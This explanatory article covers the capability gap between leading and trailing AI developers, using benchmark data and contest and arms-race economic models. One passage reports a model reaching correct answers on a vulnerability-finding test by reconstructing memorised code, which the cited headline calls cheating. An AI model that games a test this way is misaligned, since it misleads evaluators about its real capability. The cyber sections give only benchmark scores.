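# Competition between leading and trailing AI developers

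## Leading and trailing developers and the distance between them

Only a few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), all Chinese, follow some months behind. Meta and xAI in the United States and Mistral in France have also trailed at one time or another. Followers often have fewer or weaker chips, yet several have stayed within a year of the leaders, and some charge much less for similar work. Research on this competition draws on the economics of contests, theories of arms races and a growing body of measurements. Most of the data comes from the rivalry between the United States and China, though the same mechanisms operate between firms in one country.

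The leading developer, or leader, has the most capable model at a given date. A trailing developer, known in formal models as the laggard or follower, is one whose best model is less capable than the leader's. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run, whereas a closed model stays on machines its developer controls. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

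"Chinese", "open-weight" and "trailing" often describe the same company, and news reports switch between the terms, but they are separate properties. Most combinations of them appear among the models rated on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standardised tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8, two days before the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.0, so a leader can publish weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is American, closed and very slightly behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October, just under Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which share first place.

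### Four kinds of inequality

Competing AI developers can differ in compute, capability, how fast people adopt their products, and what they would gain by winning. Much of the confusion about who is ahead comes from treating evidence about one of these differences as evidence about another.

Models trained with very different amounts of compute can be similarly capable. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4 thus took roughly 86 times as much compute, yet it scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, a difference within the margins of error. Epoch marks the Grok estimate as speculative, and Moonshot had an extra half-year of published research to draw on. But even if the Grok estimate is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took more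 than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

Adoption is the spread of AI use among firms, governments and individuals, and a developer that trails in capability can still have widely used models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and that seven of those eight came from China. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Comparisons of adoption therefore need to specify a unit, because rankings by volume of text and by revenue can differ.

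Each side's gain from winning is the hardest of the four to observe. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the summer of 2026. A new product that earned a billion dollars a year would increase Zhipu's revenue about tenfold and Anthropic's by less than 2%. Whether that makes Zhipu keener to win depends on what Anthropic stands to lose, which benchmarks don't measure. Benchmarks also don't measure how much governments value a technical lead, and different governments may value the same lead very differently.

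Qian's December 2026 essay, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, shows how people in American policy debate mistake China's inputs (engineers, electricity and data) and outcomes (open-weight downloads and commercial roll-out) for signs that it is about to pass the United States at the frontier. Electricity is the clearest case. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry takes almost two-thirds of Chinese consumption, and surplus power cannot replace advanced chips, which are the scarce input. Qian is arguing that the US has more room to slow down than it thinks. Someone who cares mainly about commercial or military use could fairly reply that adoption matters more than the frontier, but they would still be treating the two as different things.

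### Points and months

The rest of this section is about gaps in capability, which can be read in two ways from a chart of scores over time. The vertical gap is the difference between two developers' scores on the same measure at the same date. The horizontal gap, or lag, is the time a trailing developer needs to reach a level that the leader has already reached.

What a point means depends on the index. CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

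$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A statistical fit finds the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best reproduce the successes and failures. CAISI then scales the result so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

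*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as $D - T$, where $D$ is the date the model appeared and $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Its lag was therefore 3.4 months, while it trailed the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by 9 points.

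This kind of lag is calculated at the release date and doesn't change afterward. If the trailing developer then publishes nothing for two months, its real lag is two months longer. $D - T$ is also the age of the level that the trailing developer has just matched, and the time it will need to match today's frontier could be longer or shorter. A government deciding how much of its lead it could give up needs to know how long that will take, which nobody can measure yet.

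To convert points into months, divide by the speed of the frontier:

$$\text{lag in months} \approx 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{frontier's rise in points per year}}$$

If the frontier rises about 15 points a year on the ECI, a 6-point gap equals about 5 months (12 × 6 / 15 = 4.8). At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the period since September 2024, the gap equals 5.1 months.

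The formula accurately estimated how far Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 trailed at its release, but not three days later. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it was released on 20 April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, available since March, scored 157.7, and the formula converts the 6.1-point gap to 4.9 months. That agrees almost exactly with the direct count, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's level five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to 7.8 points, which the formula converts to more than six months, although the direct count had grown by only three days.

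The formula assumes that the frontier advances at a steady rate, but it advances in steps. The formula also treats the scores as exact, but Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to almost nine months of frontier progress. A conversion for a single pair of models is probably accurate to within a couple of months.

### The measurements of 2026

The most quoted figure for general capability comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on the ECI, and finds that the open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI's figures were three months and about 7 points. At the usual rate of progress, 8 points should convert to more than six months. Closed models often jump well past the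 level that open models later reach, and measuring from the date of the jump makes the lag look shorter. This explains some of the discrepancy, though probably not all of it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* reports a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the average in points, so a longer lag would not be very surprising.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a different method in September and estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's fit puts closed models at tasks of 8 to 12 hours, with open models reaching the same point about four months later. It also shows task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed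 ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but that date is unreliable because a small error in either rate would move it a long way. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

CAISI estimates a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it level with GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI traced the difference to the choice of tests. On public competition mathematics, V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which counters the suspicion that a US agency picked the ones that made a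 Chinese model look bad, although a different set fixed in advance might have given a different estimate.

In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par overall with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI rated it on par with Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older than GLM-5.2. Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding.

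Cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks, has had the closest scrutiny because developers cannot recall a model once its weights are published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

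On the network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, and the headline range describes GLM-5.2, not V4 Pro. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they rest on few scenarios, and it thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models. For most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

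Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in the same month and, for about a week, seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a model evaluator. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 attempts to turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on that one set of 41 tasks. Both reports can be right, since a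 model can lead at building web pages and still be far behind at breaking into networks.

CAISI's latest evaluation of a Chinese model, dated 17 September, assessed GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models in that field, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor, and liken GLM-5.3 to their company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months before the paper. Both models can build complete exploits unaided, but that doesn't establish that they are equally good.

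A month later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured an actual lag for GLM-5.3. The model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index that Epoch AI first built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. The security firm Irregular then tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios. The model completed three, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This comparison is consistent with Barry's figure but too rough to confirm it.

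The November reports of a gap of "up to nine months" are much less well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* starts from an earlier range of three to six months and projects, without giving a method, that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation will stretch it to nine. It also presents Epoch's figure of six to seven months as the general difference "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but that figure covers only cyber tasks and compares GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier of half a year earlier. The article's explanation of why Chinese developers are slipping may still be correct.

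### Why the figures disagree

Putting the measured lags in order of size makes the pattern easier to see than putting them in order of date.

| Lag in months | Trailing model or group | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek's data, in CAISI |
| 3.4 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | yaroslavvb |
| 4 | best open-weight models, average | ECI | Edwards and Emberson |
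| 4 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | AISI |
| about 4 | GLM-5.2 | cyber benchmarks | CAISI |
| 4.4 | open-weight models, fitted trend | METR task lengths | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| about 6 | GLM-5.2 | benchmarks across several fields | CAISI |
| 6–7 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Barry |
| just under 7 | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | AISI |
| about 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks, two of them held out | CAISI |

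Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag range from 3.4 to almost 7 months, so the result depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Short lags come mostly from well-known public benchmarks and short tasks, while longer ones tend to come from tests that developers could not have practised on or that require a long chain of correct steps. For general capability on unfamiliar work in mid-2026, six to eight months looks like a better estimate than four.

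Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark on purpose, or the training data can happen to include the answers. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory, Help Net Security reports. Closed models do this too, so familiarity with the test material inflates scores on both sides. It distorts the gap only where one side has more of it, as the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months for the gap and CAISI's figure of eight suggests.

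Epoch and Mozilla compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. People confuse the two comparisons because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. But a strong American open-weight release would shorten the lag between open and closed models without changing the lag between Chinese and American ones.

Public figures understate the gap between leading and trailing developers when leaders keep their best models private, a caution that Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes to Epoch. On the exploit-writing benchmark in CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and GPT-5.5, the best of the generally available models tested, scored 41. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, scored 57. The gap was therefore 20 points or 36, depending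 on whether a model that most people could not use counts as the frontier. Delayed releases also distort measurements of the gap in time. If a leader holds back a finished model for three months, the follower's measured lag shrinks by up to three months, even though neither developer's capabilities have changed.

Bloomberg Intelligence said in October that Chinese models were 3% behind US models, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A percentage gap on a benchmark capped at 100 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, and it tends to shrink as models approach the maximum score.

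Changes to an index can make the gap look wider. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, three points behind Claude Fable 5. In September, after Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests, K3 scored 44, nine points behind Fable 5.1. By November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Tom's Hardware mentions another recent change of method. American models did improve in those months, but the published scores are not enough to determine how much of the increase from 3 points to 18 came from that improvement and how much from the changes in method.

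All of these comparisons concern models running on large servers, which most people who download an open-weight model don't have. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more accelerator chips. According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A company that rents an open model from a cloud provider may be four to eight months behind the frontier, and one that runs a model on its own modest hardware is considerably further behind.

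## When a trailing developer gives up, keeps going or overtakes

A developer that is four to eight months behind has to decide whether catching up is worth the money. Most of the well-known trailing AI developers have kept going, although many economic models of the same decision in lobbying, sport and patents predict that the weaker contestant will cut back or quit. The models are still useful because the assumptions that lead to quitting are explicit in each one, and at least one of those assumptions must be false for AI.

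### The Tullock contest

The simplest model bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. Two contestants each decide how much to spend, neither gets the money back, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If contestant 1 values the prize at $V_1$ and spends $e_1$, its expected gain is

$$V_1\,\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_2} - e_1.$$

Contestant 1 should raise its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when $V_1 e_2/(e_1+e_2)^2 = 1$. The same condition holds for contestant 2 with the subscripts swapped. Dividing one condition by the other gives $e_1/e_2 = V_1/V_2$, so the two sides spend in proportion to what the prize is worth to them. Substituting back gives the equilibrium, which Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, include in their comparison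 of contest models:

$$e_1 = \frac{V_1^2 V_2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{V_1 V_2^2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}.$$

If the prize is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other, they spend 22.2 and 11.1, and their chances of winning are 2/3 and 1/3. If both sides valued the prize at 100, they would spend 25 each.

The discouragement effect is economists' term for the fall in a contestant's effort caused by being behind or weaker. It explains only a small part of the weaker contestant's drop from 25 to 11.1 in this example. Most of the drop comes from valuing the prize at only 50, since a contestant with that valuation would spend just 12.5 against an equal. Facing a stronger rival lowers that from 12.5 to 11.1. The stronger contestant also spends slightly less, 22.2 instead of 25.

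*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) shows that a bigger prize for the favourite makes the underdog spend less, but a bigger prize for the underdog makes both spend more. In the example, doubling the favourite's prize to 200 cuts the underdog's spending from 11.1 to 8. Raising the underdog's prize from 50 to 80 instead raises its spending to 19.8 and the favourite's to 24.7.

Contestants can also face different costs. Suppose two developers both value the prize at 100, but the second pays twice as much as the first for each useful unit of compute because it cannot buy the best chips. The formula then gives 22.2 units for the first and 11.1 for the second, so both spend the same amount of money. A trailing developer that uses less compute may therefore be trying as hard as the leader.

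Drugov and Ryvkin argue that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis in contests where each side chooses its effort once. In the example with prizes of 100 and 50, total spending is 33.3. Two contestants with prizes of 75 each would spend more (37.5), but two with prizes of 50 each would spend less (25), so whether inequality lowers total effort depends on which equal contest is used for comparison. They also construct a contest in which the stronger side's extra effort outweighs the weaker side's reduction. In the studies of athletes they cite, the presence of a star worsened other competitors' results in golf and chess but improved them in sprinting and swimming.

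Neither side quits in a Tullock contest. Even when winning is worth 100 to one side and 10 to the other, the weaker side spends 0.8 for a 1-in-11 chance of winning. A side may quit in models where rivals watch each other's progress and respond.

### Why a small lead can end a patent race

In a patent race, only the first firm to make an invention profits from it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when such a race stays competitive. In the paper's first model, two firms pay the same amount for each month of research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery in a given month rises with its accumulated experience. The prize is large enough for one firm to profit alone, but not for both to profit if they stay to the end. Under these conditions, the follower quits at once, even if the leader started only a day earlier.

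The argument starts at the end of the race and works backwards. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the leader stays ahead and is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even if its rival never leaves. After that, the leader has no reason to stop. The follower, with slightly less experience, would still expect a loss at that point and would have to leave. Research before then costs more than it brings in on average, so the follower does best to leave immediately, even though its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's. A follower will stay in only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite, which the paper calls leapfrogging.

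Luck can give a trailing developer the prospect of overtaking. If the research requires a preliminary discovery, the trailing developer may happen to make it first. Its chance of final success then rises above the former leader's, and the former leader may quit instead.

Hidden progress can have the same effect. In another of the paper's models, a firm can take one step per period or sprint, taking two steps for more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's move only after the period ends. A follower one step behind can therefore sprint and draw level before the leader reacts. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20, and the leader has one step left. In equilibrium the leader sprints 60% of the time, which reduces the follower's average gain from sprinting to zero. The follower quits 70% of the time and wins 6% of the time. A follower two or more steps behind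 always quits. Halving the delay before firms see each other's work halves the gap at which the follower still competes, and with no delay any lead is decisive again.

### Effort when rivals are close

Followers in real races often slow down without leaving. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) lets firms choose any level of effort, with luck determining how fast that effort produces progress. In the main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached the same conclusions for a two-stage race.

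A doctoral thesis by Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, contains a version with an exact solution. It is a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. With the effort of level rivals set at 100, the solution gives these values:

| Leader's advantage in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
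|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 8/9 |

A firm works harder when completing one more stage would do more to improve its chance of winning. When rivals are level, whoever completes the next stage first becomes the favourite, so both have a lot to gain. A firm three stages behind needs a long run of successes, so one more stage hardly helps and it works less hard. The leader is by then so likely to win that it can work less hard too.

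Vickers also solved a model of a three-stage race with a fixed finishing line. A leader with one stage left wins about 80% of the time against a follower with two. Against a follower with three stages left, the leader works almost twice as hard when it has two stages left as when it has one, so having a close rival raises its effort more than being near the finish.

AI developers release new models every few months, so their competition resembles a series of races more than a single race. In Vickers's model of a series of races, the result depends on how firms compete for customers between races. If price competition is fierce, the firm with the better technology wins every race and pulls further ahead, because each new patent is worth more to it than to its rival. If competition is milder and each innovation is modest, the trailing firm can win the next race, and the lead changes hands repeatedly.

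Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, describe a similar split between close and distant rivals. In their model, competition pushes level rivals to innovate to escape each other, but discourages firms that are behind, because catching up would bring little profit. In patent data from British firms, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, as these two effects together would predict. Unlike in Vickers's model, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances, so the gap never exceeds one step. The leader therefore has nothing to gain from pulling further ahead, and the follower does the research.

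### Followers in the laboratory

Real followers are more persistent than the theory predicts, at least when the stakes are small. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 two-player races based on the 1983 model with hidden effort, investing 0, 1 or 2 points in each round. On average, tied players invested about 1.7 points, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. The theory predicts this order, but it also predicts that followers two or more points behind will invest nothing. Despite the followers' persistence, players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

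An earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002), also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the Harris and Vickers model only limited support. Leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately behind, and races didn't turn into near-monopolies as the gap grew. These results cannot explain why AI developers persist, because a player who wastes a few dollars in a two-hour session has much less reason to stop than a company spending billions.

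### Why trailing AI developers are still racing

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro by November, without ever taking the overall lead. Zhipu followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 within about three months. But the American start-ups Inflection AI and Adept stopped competing in 2024 after Microsoft and Amazon hired their founders and many of their staff. A list of today's trailing developers leaves out such cases and so exaggerates how persistent followers are. Still, several followers have stayed in for years, whereas the first patent-race model predicts that every follower will quit.

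Overtaking has so far happened among developers that were already close. On the Epoch index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI led again by March 2026. Kimi K3 beat the American leaders at building web pages but not in general capability. This fits the theoretical models' prediction that the lead changes hands between close rivals, but those models also predict that distant rivals will give up or nearly stop trying.

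Part of the explanation could be that AI developers see each other's progress late. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a delay between what an AI firm has built internally and what its rivals can observe. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But in the 1983 model, hidden progress helps a follower only if it can catch up before the leader notices. Moonshot showed its progress about every three months, and most estimates put the leading Chinese developers more than three months behind. The leader's secrecy also means that followers are further behind than they can see. They may be overrating their chances, but there is no sign that Moonshot or Zhipu would stop if it knew more.

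Outside money may also keep a trailing developer going, because firms in these models leave when they expect a loss. Alibaba and Meta can pay for AI research out of other businesses, and a government may back a developer for reasons that have little to do with profit. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers show that the winner depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works, so a patient backer with a lot at stake could keep a follower in the race. Vickers's thesis adds that a player gains an advantage if its main aim is to stop its rival from winning, as may be true of some governments. It is hard to establish how much support governments give, however, and xAI and Mistral have kept going with money from private investors. Those investors presumably expect a return, which would be strange if only the leader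 could earn one.

Learning from rivals matters more. In the early patent-race models, a firm advances only through its own spending. In AI, published research probably helped Kimi K2.5 match Grok 4 with a small fraction of the compute. Kassab and Xie allowed for learning by giving both players a bonus point whenever both invested. Players invested about 0.8 points more after a round with a bonus, partly because only players who were already investing could receive one. Since both players received the same bonus, the gap between them didn't change, and in equilibrium a follower two points behind still quit. Learning keeps a follower in the race only if it helps the follower more than the leader, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. That is probably true in AI, where the follower can learn more from the leader than the leader can from the follower.

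Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case of learning, in which every AI laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and the contest for first place would disappear. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, so a leader can still gain a few months. A follower that only copies will not overtake the leader, but it can stay close for much less than the leader spent. How fast the gap closes then depends on how quickly the cost of copying falls.

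The single-prize assumption fails most clearly. Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that the market could not support two firms to the end, and noted that a lead cannot drive out a rival that would profit from staying anyway. Suppose a follower must spend 15 for a one-in-ten chance of a prize of 100. Its expected winnings are 10, so it quits. If a loser still earns 10, the follower's expected income rises to 19 and it stays. Zhipu took in $105 million in 2025 without ever leading, and Chinese open-weight models are among the most used on OpenRouter, although closed providers took nearly all the revenue there in 2025. Zhipu's revenue may also fall well short of its research costs, in which case its backers are funding it in the hope of later gains.

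Fudenberg and Koh replace the single prize with a continuing flow of profit. Before any disaster, firm $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0,$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ its rival's. A rival's progress reduces a firm's profit but never to zero, and equal progress by both raises both profits. This is a better description of AI companies in 2026 than a race for one patent. It cannot explain why followers stay, though, because the model treats development as free and so gives nobody a reason to quit.

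Developers could again compete for a single prize if AI systems took over most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow into one that no follower could close. Gan models that period as a contest in which arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A trailing developer that expected such a contest to begin soon would have a strong reason to speed up if it was close behind the leader. The patent-race models suggest that it would give up if it was far behind.

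## Cheap countermeasures and contests on several fronts

A distant follower in a patent race has little reason to continue, because both firms are after the same invention. A weaker side has better prospects if it can build something different that counters what the stronger side has built, because then it doesn't have to catch up. A navy that cannot afford battleships can lay mines, for example. The weaker side's chances depend on what the countermeasure costs, how many places its rival has to protect and how fast its rival adapts.

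### Attack against defence in biology

Biologists call this an asymmetric arms race. In an evolutionary arms race, an adaptation in one lineage favours a counter-adaptation in another, which favours a further adaptation in the first. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) divides these races into symmetric ones, where like competes with like, and asymmetric ones, where attack competes with defence. Males that grow larger to fight other males are in a symmetric race. Cuckoos are in an asymmetric race with the birds whose nests they lay in, as the hosts get better at recognising foreign eggs and the cuckoos lay eggs that are harder to recognise.

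The stakes are often unequal too. Dawkins and Krebs named this the life-dinner principle, after a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Natural selection acts more strongly on the speed of rabbits because a fox can lose the chase and still breed, whereas a rabbit cannot. A lineage under strong selection may then evolve faster than its opponent. Similarly, in a Tullock contest, the side that values the prize more spends more. But selection works whether or not the rabbit understands its situation, whereas a government has to notice that it has more to lose and find the money to respond.

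Dawkins and Krebs thought that symmetric races between different species were unlikely to matter much, because competing species tend to diverge instead of escalating. A trailing AI developer that concentrates on cheap coding models and leaves the rest to the leader diverges in a similar way.

### The Colonel Blotto game

When a stronger side has to defend many places at once, the weaker side can concentrate on a few of them. The standard model of this is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two sides each divide a fixed amount of resources among $n$ fronts without seeing the other's choice. Whoever puts more on a front wins it, each side tries to win as many fronts as possible, and unused resources are worth nothing.

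Unless one side is overwhelmingly stronger, any fixed plan is a mistake, because a rival that guessed it could beat it. Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, worked out how each side should randomise. Let the weaker side have resources $W$ and the stronger side $S$, with at least three fronts and $W/S$ greater than $2/n$. The stronger side puts a random amount on every front, with all amounts between 0 and $2S/n$ equally likely. The weaker side leaves each front empty with probability $1 - W/S$ and otherwise chooses from the same range. The amounts also have to add up to each side's total, and much of the proof consists of showing that they can. The result is

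$$\text{fronts the weaker side expects to win} = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{W}{S}.$$

Suppose there are ten fronts, and the stronger side has 100 units against the weaker side's 50. The stronger side puts between 0 and 20 units on each front, 10 on average. The weaker side contests each front only half the time. When it does, it also puts in between 0 and 20 units, so it wins half of those contests. It therefore expects to win a quarter of the fronts, or 2.5.

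If the weaker side put 5 units on every front, it would lose all ten to a rival that put 10 on each. But an even split loses every front only if the rival anticipates it or happens to split evenly too. Against a rival that randomises as Roberson prescribes, each unit adds 1/20 to the chance of winning its front, up to 20 units per front, so an even split would also win 2.5 fronts on average. This follows from the calculations in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008). The weaker side leaves fronts empty at random so that its rival has nothing to exploit.

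Luck helps the weaker side more than surprise does. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe a version in which every front is a Tullock contest, so the larger force is more likely to win but not certain to. If all fronts are equally valuable, each side does best by spreading its resources evenly. The weaker side then wins each front with probability 50/150, and wins 3.3 of the ten on average.

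A very weak side does worse than the formula suggests. If the larger force always wins each of ten fronts, a side with 10 units against 100 wins none of them, because its rival can match its entire force on every front. With 15 units it expects to win about 6.7% of the fronts, according to Roberson's corrected solution in *Errata* (2010). With 14 fronts, its share would rise to 7.5%, and more fronts would not raise it further. A weak side may therefore want to open new fronts. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (2010), Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson let both sides add fronts, and found that the weaker side does so if the inequality is large enough, while the stronger side never does.

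### The cost of stopping an attack

In Blotto, a unit of resources is equally useful to both sides, but attack and defence rarely cost the same. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping an attack divided by the attacker's cost of making it, so a ratio above 1 means the defender pays more.

In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down a few of them. Many of the drones were Gerberas, foam and plywood decoys that cost roughly $10,000 each. A Sidewinder, a short-range missile such fighters carry, costs $400,000 or more. A defender that fires one missile per drone therefore spends at least 40 times as much as the attacker, before counting flying hours and missiles that miss. At that rate, the defender would run out of money first even with ten times its rival's budget.

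The ratio doesn't include the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Spending $400,000 is a bargain if it saves a power station but protects nothing if the target is a decoy, and the pilot may not be able to tell a decoy from an armed drone in time. The defender can also lower the ratio by finding a cheaper weapon. An interceptor that cost $5,000 and always hit would bring it down to 0.5.

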